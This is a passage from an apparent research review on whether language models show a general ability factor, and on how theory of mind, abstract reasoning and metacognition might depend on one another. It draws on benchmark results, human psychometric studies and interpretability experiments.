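| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: −0.2 | Unaltered | +0.2 | Qwen3 30B: −0.2 | Unaltered | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16.7 | 44.7 | 28.8 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 35.3 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
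| AGIEval | 33.4 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| BBH | 38.6 | 45.1 | 35.2 | 41.5 | 36.4 | 38.0 |

Llama got worse on all four benchmarks in both directions, so some of the damage was general, but it was too uneven to look like a decline in a single general ability. At +0.2, Llama lost 36% of its score on MMLU-Pro but only 5% on MMLU-Redux, although both consist largely of academic exam questions. At −0.15, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 45% to 32%, while its score on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K rose from 32% to 55%.

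The gain on GSM8K may not mean the model became better at arithmetic. Luan and colleagues told it to answer without showing any reasoning, so a damaged model that worked through the problem anyway could score higher. The large gain disappeared when they allowed reasoning.

Some of Qwen's gains are doubtful too. The unaltered model scored twice as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU-Redux, although MMLU-Pro is the harder test. It also scored 2% on a multiple-choice task about the timing of events, far below chance, and the alteration raised this to 52%. The unaltered model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the result illustrates process overlap, because many benchmarks require the skill of answering in the expected form.

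Luan and colleagues also checked whether factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning could explain the pattern. An AI judge rated how much each subtask depended on each ability, but the ratings explained only 26% of the variance in score changes across all the subtasks. The experiment weakens the idea of a single general ability but provides little support for these three. Because it altered every feed-forward layer at once, it can't show whether damage to one part would lower every score, as a local brain injury might.

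The general factor became stronger when Zhang and colleagues gave every model equal preparation, so unequal preparation by developers can't be its main cause, at least in that sample. The conversation-tuned models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were slightly lower on g, whereas we would expect them to be higher if instruction following were the main shared process, though other differences between the models could explain this.

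Researchers could also use Zhang and colleagues' design to test the prediction from sampling directly. They would test each fine-tuned model on the benchmarks it wasn't tuned for, measure how far each skill transfers, and compare the transfers with the original correlations.

### Achievement or intelligence

Researchers also disagree about whether a general factor in language models reflects intelligence or only learning. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai defined artificial intelligence as a system's maximum capacity to complete novel standardised tasks. They argued that language models might instead show "artificial achievement", which is expertise acquired through training. Ilić and Gignac left the question open.

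The general factor might reflect achievement rather than a general ability to reason, because language models learn from vast amounts of text that includes many problems like those in the benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no good test of reasoning about unfamiliar material. Krakauer cites a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that developers can make a model skilled at a task with enough training data, without creating any general ability to reason.

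The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar point in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Engineers had designed Watson for that kind of question. Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. At the easier level, engineers could supply data and algorithms for the tests afterwards. At the harder level, the computer would have to organise its own information, and Detterman would count only success at this level as intelligence.

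By contrast, Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have partly met the harder challenge, because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmark questions. Contamination weakens this argument, since the questions can still end up in the training data. They also argue that doing well at arithmetic requires being precise and correcting errors over several steps, which should help with many other tasks. Arithmetic is a strong indicator of g in people too.

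Later evidence has strengthened this side. Ilić and Gignac cite studies up to 2024 in which models often failed to apply what they had learned to new problems, but by August 2026 the best models were probably above the average person on puzzles with unfamiliar rules, according to the four-ability scale described in the previous section. Memorized benchmark answers also don't fully explain the factor, because the rankings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment agreed closely with how well the models predicted newly written text, although predicting text is itself a learned skill.

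A positive manifold doesn't show whether tests measure ability or achievement, because achievement tests produce one too, as Spearman's school subjects did. Jensen explains the link between achievement and g by arguing that people gain knowledge by applying a more basic reasoning ability to learning. Among pupils with similar schooling, those with more of this ability learn more from the same lessons, so achievement is a reasonable guide to it.

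AI models don't all get similar training. One may score higher than another because it learns more from each page of text, or because its developer trained it on far more text with far more compute. To separate these explanations, researchers could train different models on the same text with the same compute, then test them on problems written afterwards. Even if the amount of training explained all the differences between models, every model might still be able to solve unfamiliar problems.

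## How theory of mind, abstract reasoning and metacognition are expected to depend on one another

Tests of theory of mind, abstract reasoning and metacognition require some of the same steps, even though the three seem like different abilities. How much they overlap affects whether we should expect AI systems to differ on three factors or on one.

### What a task for each ability demands

The best-known test of theory of mind is a false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. To answer correctly, the child has to notice that Sally didn't see the move, work out that she still believes the marble is in the basket, and set aside the fact that it is in the box. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) describes the original experiment, in which most children aged 5 to 9 answered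 correctly but those aged 3 and 4 did not.

Almost all adults pass, so the story can't show how adults differ. Navarro therefore used harder tests, such as the director task. The participant sees objects on a shelf, some of them hidden from a "director" standing behind it. If the director asks for the small cup, the participant has to ignore an even smaller cup that the director can't see. Adults chose correctly on 59% of these trials, compared with 94% when there was no competing object.

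A matrix puzzle tests abstract reasoning. It shows eight figures in a three-by-three grid with the ninth missing. The number of dots might increase from left to right while the shape changes from row to row. The solver has to discover these rules, keep them in mind and combine them to choose the missing figure from eight options. The solver doesn't have to consider anyone's beliefs and needs little outside knowledge.

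In a confidence judgement, a common test of metacognition, a person answers a question and then rates how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose two people each answer 70% of questions correctly. One reports 90% confidence after every right answer and 50% after every wrong one, while the other reports 78% every time. Both average 78% confidence, but only the first person can tell right answers from wrong ones.

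Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. It tends to rise with skill at the task itself, because a person who knows more also has more information for judging an answer. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, corrected for this with a measure called metacognitive efficiency. It starts from

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

In a choice between options A and B, $H$ is how often the person picks A when A is right, $F$ is how often they pick A when B is right, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with $H$ = 84% and $F$ = 16% has a $d'$ of about 2.

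Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that would produce a person's confidence ratings if they rated their confidence using all the information behind their answers. Efficiency is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A person with a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.5 has an efficiency of 0.75, and so does a person with a $d'$ of 1 and a meta-$d'$ of 0.75. Without dividing by $d'$, metacognition scores would correlate with reasoning partly because better reasoners answer the questions more accurately.

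### Four hypotheses

The three abilities could be related in at least four ways:

- General factor: g accounts for everything the three abilities share.
- Reasoning: theory of mind and metacognition both depend on abstract reasoning. Working out what Sally believes means combining several facts, and so does judging whether an answer is plausible.
- Mental states: theory of mind and metacognition share a capacity to represent beliefs and other mental states, which matrix puzzles don't require.
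- Separate abilities: the three vary independently.

These hypotheses are about differences between people, or between AI models. If every model in a sample can do the reasoning that a false-belief story needs, differences in reasoning won't predict which models pass.

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) defends a strong version of the mental-states hypothesis. He compares four accounts of how metacognition relates to mindreading, another name for theory of mind. The two could be independent systems, or one mechanism with two kinds of access. Metacognition could come first, with mindreading built on it, or mindreading could come first. Carruthers argues for the last account, in which we learn about our own beliefs by turning our mindreading on ourselves. For example, someone who notices that they hesitated might infer that they are unsure.

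Some critics who replied in the same journal agreed that the two abilities are linked, but thought that a single mechanism has a different kind of access to our own minds than to other people's. On either view, we would expect people who are good at mindreading to be good at metacognition too, even among people who reason equally well. Such a correlation would support a shared capacity, but would not show which view of introspection is right.

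### Theory of mind and reasoning in people

Navarro gave nine tests to 203 American adults recruited online. The three theory-of-mind tests were the director task, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (choosing the word that describes the feeling in a photograph of someone's eyes) and a test of noticing when a remark in a short story could upset a character. Three tests measured reasoning about unfamiliar material, including matrix puzzles, and three measured vocabulary and general knowledge. The following table shows the averages of the published correlations within and between these groups.

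| | Theory of mind | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.20 | | |
| Reasoning | 0.28 | 0.47 | |
| Knowledge | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The theory-of-mind tests correlate more strongly with the reasoning tests than with one another. Dividing the average correlation between the two groups by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each group, as for Ilić and Gignac's language-model tests, gives an estimated correlation of 0.91 between theory of mind and reasoning. The estimate for reasoning and knowledge is only 0.65. Measurement error explains little of the weak correlation among the theory-of-mind tests. Correcting for it raises their average correlation from 0.20 to 0.28, and the reasoning tests' average from 0.47 to 0.58.

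A model with three factors, one for each group of tests, produced impossible correlations above 1 between theory of mind and the other factors. The model worked only after Navarro let the Eyes test load on reasoning as well. Even then, its comparative fit index was 0.89, against 0.88 for a model that put the theory-of-mind tests under reasoning. Parallel analysis kept two factors. Navarro concludes that theory of mind is a set of several abilities, related to intelligence but distinct from it. The data support the claim that it is several abilities better than the claim that it is distinct from intelligence.

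The correlations also allow a rough check of the reasoning hypothesis. Holding matrix scores constant lowers the correlations among the three theory-of-mind tests from 0.17–0.24 to 0.05–0.12, too low to distinguish from zero in this sample. Holding number-series scores constant lowers them less, to 0.07–0.20. Reasoning could therefore explain most of the small overlap among these tests. But the director task also requires people to ignore a tempting object, and Navarro did not subtract performance on a control version that requires this without a director, so self-control may explain part of the task's correlation with reasoning.

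Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018), in *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind*, estimated students' g from the ACT, an American college admissions test. This estimate correlated at 0.65 with a theory-of-mind factor based on two tests, the Eyes test and a short-story test, but at only about 0.34 with each test alone. The two tests correlated with each other at only 0.27, so each would load on the factor at about $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, which gives the lower correlation of 0.65 × 0.52 = 0.34.

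The parts of the ACT subtests unrelated to g did not predict theory of mind, so Coyle and colleagues conclude that the link between the ACT and theory of mind reflects "not much more than g". This conclusion covers only what the ACT can predict, which may not be everything the theory-of-mind tests measure. If the theory-of-mind tests shared only g, they would correlate at 0.34² = 0.12. With g held constant, a correlation of about 0.17 remains between them.

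Language may explain much of the link in these data. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, analysed 278 students from a larger dataset that included Coyle and colleagues' data. The correlation between g and theory of mind was 0.57, and the ACT English test contributed most to it. Mathematics scores correlated at 0.20 with the Eyes test and 0.24 with the story test, but both correlations fall almost to zero when English scores are held constant. Both theory-of-mind tests use words, so verbal skill could easily affect scores on them. The ACT has no matrix puzzles, so this study is less informative about abstract reasoning than Navarro's.

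All three studies used the Eyes test, whose validity is doubtful. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, cite published estimates of its omega hierarchical, the share of variance in total scores that comes from one general factor. These estimates range from 0.32 to 0.50, far below the 0.80 that Higgins and colleagues consider acceptable. The weak correlations between theory-of-mind tests may therefore be partly due to this test being poor, rather than to theory of mind having several parts.

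*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6. Executive function, which includes holding back a tempting response and keeping information in mind, correlated at 0.38 with understanding false beliefs. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse. This fits the idea that theory of mind depends on more general processes. But executive function is not the same as abstract reasoning, and another cause, such as home environment, could affect executive function first and theory of mind later.

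Twin studies can help check for such causes, because twins share a home and many or all of their genes. The editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* describes a study by Isaksson and colleagues of 311 twin pairs, 177 of which included at least one twin with autism or another neurodevelopmental condition. People with lower IQs did worse on the Eyes test, but the link was weaker when the researchers compared twins within a pair. So shared genes or upbringing probably explain some of the relationship, and the reasoning hypothesis can explain only the rest.

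### Metacognition in people

Metacognition is less closely tied to intelligence. A meta-analysis of 149 samples found a weak correlation overall, and the correlation varied with how researchers measured metacognition. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* describes three positions: metacognition is part of intelligence, the two are independent, or they partly overlap (the "mixed model"). It favours the mixed model because most studies find low or medium correlations.

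*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports almost no correlation between metacognitive ability and the share of correct answers, at −0.03 in a memory task and 0.06 in a task where the best choice changes over time. Metacognitive ability in one task correlated at 0.37 with metacognitive ability in the other. The 95% intervals for the two near-zero correlations extend from about −0.27 to 0.31, so a modest relationship with skill is still possible, and neither task is a test of g.

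If metacognition is one ability, people who judge their answers accurately in one kind of task should also do so in others. Mazancieux and colleagues tested this with 181 young adults, who answered 40 two-option questions in each of four tasks. The table shows how performance and metacognitive efficiency correlated across the tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Performance | Efficiency | 95% interval for efficiency |
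|---|---|---|---|
| Word memory, counting dots | 0.04 | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.60 |
| Word memory, general knowledge | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Word memory, mental juggling | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Counting dots, general knowledge | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Counting dots, mental juggling | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.89 |
| General knowledge, mental juggling | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |

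In the dot task, participants judged which of two circles held more dots. In the juggling task, they briefly saw a string such as 7A5N2, then had to pick the answer with the right sum and letters. People who were good at judging dots were no better than others at general knowledge, but those who judged the accuracy of their own answers well in one task tended to do so in the other. This is good evidence that some part of metacognition is separate from skill at particular tasks.

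The size of that part is uncertain. The efficiency correlations come from a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's efficiency together and allows for the noise in each person's 40 ratings. When the researchers calculated efficiency separately for each person, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25. If noise explains the whole difference, the reliability of the separate estimates was only about 0.3. Simulations supported the hierarchical model, but the researchers had registered a different analysis. This noise is easier to reduce when testing language models, because they can answer thousands of questions.

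Later studies found a weaker common factor than the highest of these correlations suggest. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study that controlled for cognitive ability, found up to 15 to 20% shared variance across visual perception, memory and knowledge, or a correlation of about 0.4. Surprisingly, the lowest correlation was between two similar knowledge tasks, about nutrition and economics. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, a set of three studies with Mazancieux as lead author, covered ten tasks and between 253 and 547 adults. A confirmatory factor analysis showed only weak generality, with one metacognitive module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones.

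Experiments provide some support for a link between metacognition and theory of mind. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested young people with autism, who tend to have difficulty with mindreading. These participants were less accurate than other young people on an explicit metacognition task, but not on an implicit one. In a second experiment, adults were less accurate on the explicit task, but not the implicit one, when they also did a task that involved mindreading. Any distracting task might have the same effect, so the researchers added other secondary tasks in a third experiment.

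The evidence from autism is mixed. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) measured metacognition by asking people to bet on their answers. Metacognition was related to mindreading among students and in a general sample. But adults with an autism diagnosis bet as accurately as others of the same age and IQ, although they took longer. They may have used a slower method to reach the same accuracy, or accurate metacognition may not need much mindreading. The link between metacognition and mindreading also need not come from a shared capacity to represent mental states, since reasoning or verbal ability could contribute to both.

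### Why three tests are not enough

None of these studies gave the same people several tests of all three abilities. A researcher with one test of each might find the following correlations across a set of language models:

| | Reasoning | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.60 | |
| Metacognition | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A single factor fits these numbers exactly, which seems to support the general-factor hypothesis. The loading for reasoning is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40 / 0.30} = 0.89$, and the same calculation gives 0.67 for theory of mind and 0.45 for metacognition.

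The reasoning hypothesis does nearly as well. If reasoning is the only thing that theory of mind and metacognition share, they should no longer correlate among models with the same reasoning score. The formula for a correlation between $T$ and $M$ with $R$ held constant is

$$r_{TM \cdot R} = \frac{r_{TM} - r_{RT}\,r_{RM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RT}^2)(1-r_{RM}^2)}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.24}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.84}} = 0.08$$

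Distinguishing the remaining correlation of 0.08 from zero would take nearly 1,200 unrelated models. Even a clearly nonzero value wouldn't refute the reasoning hypothesis, because no reasoning test is perfect. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, true reasoning correlates at 0.67 with theory of mind and 0.45 with metacognition. The product of these is 0.30, which matches the observed correlation between theory of mind and metacognition, so reasoning alone could explain it. The remaining 0.08 could also come from a shared capacity to represent mental states. The data are clear evidence against only one of the four hypotheses, that the abilities are fully separate.

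A single factor fits any three positive correlations unless one of them is smaller than the product of the other two, so results from three tests can rarely count against it. If theory of mind and metacognition correlated at 0.20 in this example, a single factor would fail because the reasoning loading would be 1.10, above the maximum of 1.

### Several tests in several formats

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a better design in 1959, which they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure each ability in several formats and use the same formats for every ability. For language models, it could look like this:

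| Format | Theory of mind | Abstract reasoning | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick where a character will look | Pick the missing figure | Pick a level of confidence |
| Written answer | Explain what a character believes | State the rule behind a pattern | Identify doubtful steps in a solution |
| Game | Act on what another player knows | Find the rules of a new game | Bet points on an answer |

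Nine tests have 36 correlations. Nine of these are between tests of the same ability in different formats, nine are between different abilities in the same format, and 18 are between tests that share neither. Suppose every test loads 0.8 on its ability and 0.4 on its format, the abilities correlate at 0.5, and formats are independent of abilities and of one another. The expected correlations are then:

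- same ability, different formats: 0.8² = 0.64
- different abilities, same format: 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.4² = 0.48
- different abilities, different formats: 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32

Dividing 0.32 by 0.64 recovers the true correlation of 0.5 between the abilities. If the three abilities were one, tests in different formats would correlate at 0.64 even if researchers had designed them to measure different abilities, so the ratio would be 1.

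Using fewer formats would bias the estimated correlation between abilities. If all the tests were multiple choice, tests of the same ability would correlate at 0.80 and tests of different abilities at 0.48, giving an estimate of 0.6. If each ability had its own format, the figures would be 0.80 and 0.32, giving an estimate of 0.4 for the same abilities.

In research on human metacognition, the measurement format can strongly affect the results. In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, scores for several metacognitive skills all correlated positively when measured by questionnaire, but not when researchers coded them from people thinking aloud. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* notes that questionnaires correlate weakly at best with performance-based measures. A language model's description of how well it checks its work would therefore be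 a poor substitute for comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

Testing properly for a general factor requires at least four groups of tests, so even nine good tests of three abilities aren't enough. Adding a fourth ability that has little to do with mental states, such as factual knowledge, and measuring it in the same formats would solve this. The hypotheses would then differ on which correlations should remain after holding reasoning constant.

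| Hypothesis | Correlation with reasoning | Theory of mind and metacognition, reasoning held constant | Theory of mind and knowledge, reasoning held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Reasoning | Positive | About zero | About zero |
| Mental states | Any | Positive | About zero |
| Separate abilities | About zero | About zero | About zero |

For example, suppose the abilities load on g at 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for theory of mind, 0.8 for knowledge and 0.6 for metacognition. With reasoning held constant, theory of mind would still correlate at 0.16 with metacognition and 0.25 with knowledge. If reasoning loaded on g at 1, both of these correlations would be zero, and the general-factor and reasoning hypotheses would lead to the same predictions. If g accounts for all the differences in all four abilities, no differences remain to correlate once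 reasoning is held constant. Ratios close to 1 between every pair of abilities would then be the evidence for a general factor.

Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.16 would take about 300 unrelated models, even with perfect measurement. Researchers would also have to choose models of similar age or adjust for release date, and use tests hard enough to separate the best models.

Correlations alone wouldn't show which ability depends on which. If theory of mind and metacognition both depended on abstract reasoning, they would be unrelated once reasoning was held constant. The same would be true if theory of mind improved reasoning and reasoning improved metacognition. Training experiments could separate these cases. If the first is correct, training a model on abstract puzzles should improve its theory of mind and metacognition, while training it on false-belief stories should leave its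 puzzle scores unchanged.

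## What tests of language models show about the three abilities

No published factor analysis of a large sample of language models seems to cover theory of mind, abstract reasoning and metacognition together. *CogBattery* comes closest. Its 13 tasks include two tests of theory of mind and two of metacognition, but none of abstract reasoning. The other nine tasks measure working memory, self-control (such as naming a colour while ignoring a distracting word) and memory for lists and stories.

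Among the 54 models, these groups of tasks showed no sign of being separate factors. The average correlation between tasks was 0.02 lower within groups than between groups (95% interval −0.09 to +0.07). The researchers also predicted each task score from the first principal component. Adding the model's scores on the other tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well. In simulated data with groups about as distinct as they are in people, random groupings rarely did as well as the actual groups, so the test would probably have detected groups that distinct.

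We can learn little from this about theory of mind and metacognition, because the tests of both were weak. In one metacognition task, models bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 made the same bet every time. On the false-belief stories, between 16 and 34 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented them. Such tests can't rank models against each other when they all make the same bets or all get full marks.

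The first component explained 39% of the variance. That would imply a correlation of about 0.34 if every pair of tasks correlated equally, less than half the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among exam-style tests. Short cognitive tasks may have less in common than ordinary benchmarks do, though the two studies also tested different models.

### Abstract reasoning

The general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models, with 75% of the variance, came from ten widely used benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. They concluded that these benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and built a set of tests called NeuroCognition to measure abilities the benchmarks might miss. It adapts three tests that psychologists use with people:

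- Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing figure in a grid
- a spatial working memory test, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already ruled out
- the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which involves working out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number, and noticing when the rule changes

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared the results with scores on general benchmarks and on benchmarks that seem to require the same ability. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

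| NeuroCognition score | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests | Average of 11 general benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 |
| Matrices shown as images | ARC-AGI-2 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Spatial working memory, text | Questions on a long, divided-up passage | 10 | 0.43 |
| Card sorting, text | Switching between tasks in a conversation | 10 | 0.24 |

The combined score follows general capability closely. But scores on the image matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 and at only 0.09 with the general average. A separate abstract-reasoning factor would produce this pattern, but so could chance. The 0.87 is based on six models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99. Even if the 0.09 is based on all ten models, its 95% interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68.

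The image matrices also test how well a model reads pictures. Models generally did worse on images than on text versions of the same tests. People found the images easier, solving 81% of the image matrices but only 43 to 44% of the text ones in a pilot with nine participants per format. The image scores may therefore differ from the general average because of the models' vision rather than their reasoning.

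The answer format matters as well. On text matrices with eight options, Grok 4 Fast scored 69%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When the models had to write the missing item themselves, GPT-5 came first with 61%, ahead of Grok 4 Fast with 56% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 39%. The puzzles were the same, so a study with only one format could easily mistake skill with that format for abstract reasoning. (The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for the Claude and Grok models, which otherwise ran out of space, and this may have affected the comparison.)

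Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that NeuroCognition measures distinct abilities beyond general capability. But they didn't include its three tests in the factor analysis, and ten models would have been far too few to do so. The low correlations for card sorting and spatial working memory are weak evidence of distinct abilities, because those tests also did not correlate reliably with the benchmarks chosen to match them.

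#### From under 1% to over 70%

ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in small game-like environments without explaining the rules. When the test launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). These two models also ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

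In March, ARC-AGI-3 separated people from models but hardly separated the models from one another. The gap between people and models made it natural to think that the benchmark measured something others missed.

A test can seem to measure a separate ability when it is too hard for current models, even if its scores depend only on general capability. Suppose a model's score depends only on its general capability $C$, through the logistic curve used for Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 7. Models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 would score 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.7%. Chance variation would hide these differences, so the test would correlate weakly with other benchmarks. Later models with capabilities of 6, 7 and 8 would score 27%, 50% and 73%, and the test would then correlate strongly with other benchmarks.

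Two high scores aren't enough to establish how strongly ARC-AGI-3 now correlates with other benchmarks across many models. Developers may also have worked specifically on this kind of task after the launch. Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points above its standard result, while the two models were only 9 points apart on the standard setup. Every leading model may soon score close to 100%, and the test would then stop being informative.

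### Theory of mind

Language models can pass the standard false-belief story, but small changes to it sometimes make them fail. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, cite a study that varied who enters, leaves, speaks and moves objects, and searched for the hardest combinations. On those stories, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, conclude that the datasets on which models do well are easier than others, probably because they contain patterns that give away the answers.

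A model can fail on a harder story for at least three reasons. It may misread an event, lose track of where things are after several events, or have all the facts right but draw the wrong conclusion about what someone believes. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. In their method, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and records the state of the world after each. The model then uses this record to answer the question.

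GPT-4o was tested on MMToM-QA, whose questions cover one person's beliefs and goals during household activities, and MuMa-ToM, whose scenarios involve several people acting and talking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| With its own list of actions | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| With the program's record as well | 88.3 | 88.8 |
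| People | 82.5 | 93.5 |

On MMToM-QA, the list of actions removed 41% of GPT-4o's original errors, and the program's record removed another 28%. On MuMa-ToM, the figures were 65% and 16%. Yi and colleagues read 40 of the remaining failures and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or goals and 13 to a faulty record. If that split holds for both benchmarks, such reasoning caused only about a fifth of the original errors on MMToM-QA and an eighth on MuMa-ToM.

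These shares depend on how one separates tracking from theory of mind. The program also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. Working out that Sally didn't see the marble move is a large part of a false-belief task, so some of what the method treats as tracking is what a psychologist would call theory of mind. The benchmarks also cover more than beliefs. Without help, GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of belief questions on MMToM-QA but only 44% of goal questions. With the full method it reached 91% and 86%, so most of the improvement on that benchmark came from goal questions.

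The causes of errors also needn't be the causes of differences between models. Without help, Kimi K2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54%, 61% and 69% on MMToM-QA. With the full method, they scored 75%, 88% and 91%. The range, which is the kind of difference a factor analysis would use, barely changed, from 15 points to 16. Weaker models made more mistakes when translating the story, so the differences may now come partly from that step.

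#### Shared machinery inside a model

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that models use general tracking to follow false-belief stories. Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They used three tasks in which a character's belief, a photograph, or a copied variable in a short Python program goes out of date. For each task, they ran two versions of a prompt through Qwen2.5-14B, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads.

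One group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether the record still matched the world. Later heads retrieved the answer. The heads' effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their effects for photographs and at 0.87 with their effects for code. The researchers also added the activity that marks an out-of-date photograph while the model answered a question about a belief. This changed the answer slightly more than adding the equivalent activity from belief stories did.

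Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Activity taken from belief stories had 36% as much effect on code questions as activity taken from code. The experiment therefore does not rule out processes specific to beliefs or to code, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this for beliefs. They note that in people, by contrast, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the ear, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

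The 0.87 correlation is across the parts of one model, so it doesn't show that models which do well on false-belief stories also do well on code. It does make that more plausible, because a model that is bad at detecting outdated information would probably fail at both.

Finding an unfamiliar rule may be less closely involved in theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes disabling the units most active in theory-of-mind tasks in 13 models. This affected analogical reasoning comparatively little, and the paper concludes that analogies are less likely to be part of theory-of-mind tasks. If analogies are a fair test of abstract reasoning, this counts against the hypothesis that abstract reasoning explains whatever theory of mind shares with other abilities.

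#### Consistency and correlations with other tests

The same model can give different results on two versions of a theory-of-mind task. For *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 variants of a story about a character choosing between a nearby box and a basket 50 steps away. The character likes or dislikes apples and oranges and has beliefs about what each container holds. A matching set of stories replaced the fruit with film genres and the distance with a longer wait for a screening.

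In both sets, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a formal model that combines beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions for matching stories correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer beliefs from behaviour and 0.18 when it had to infer desires. Waiting 85 minutes is arguably worse than walking 50 steps, which might explain some of the differences in predicted choices but doesn't readily explain the weak correlation for desires. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

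Predicting what another person will do may also differ from acting on the prediction. *Position*, a paper that criticises theory-of-mind benchmarks, calls these literal and functional theory of mind, and argues that a model can be good at either without being good at the other. In its experiments, models had trouble adapting even to partners with very simple policies. If that pattern held across many models, theory of mind would itself be two abilities. The weak correlations between the tests in Navarro's human data also hint at this.

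Tests of the three abilities have few reported correlations with general benchmarks. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on MMLU and BBH, on conversational games such as Taboo, and on tests of separate cognitive abilities. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the benchmarks and the games. Theory of mind correlated more strongly with the games than with the benchmarks, possibly because games require social skills that question-and-answer benchmarks don't test.

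With eight models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative because researchers haven't yet designed good tests of these abilities for language models. The eight models also differed in size by a factor of ten, which alone would make many of their scores rise together.

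### Metacognition

A model's stated confidence may reflect little more than how people usually talk about confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) therefore tested models' choices instead. The models first answered a set of hard questions on science and general knowledge. In the Delegate Game, they saw the questions again and could either answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose past accuracy they had seen. A model that can recognize its likely errors should give the teammate the questions it had got wrong.

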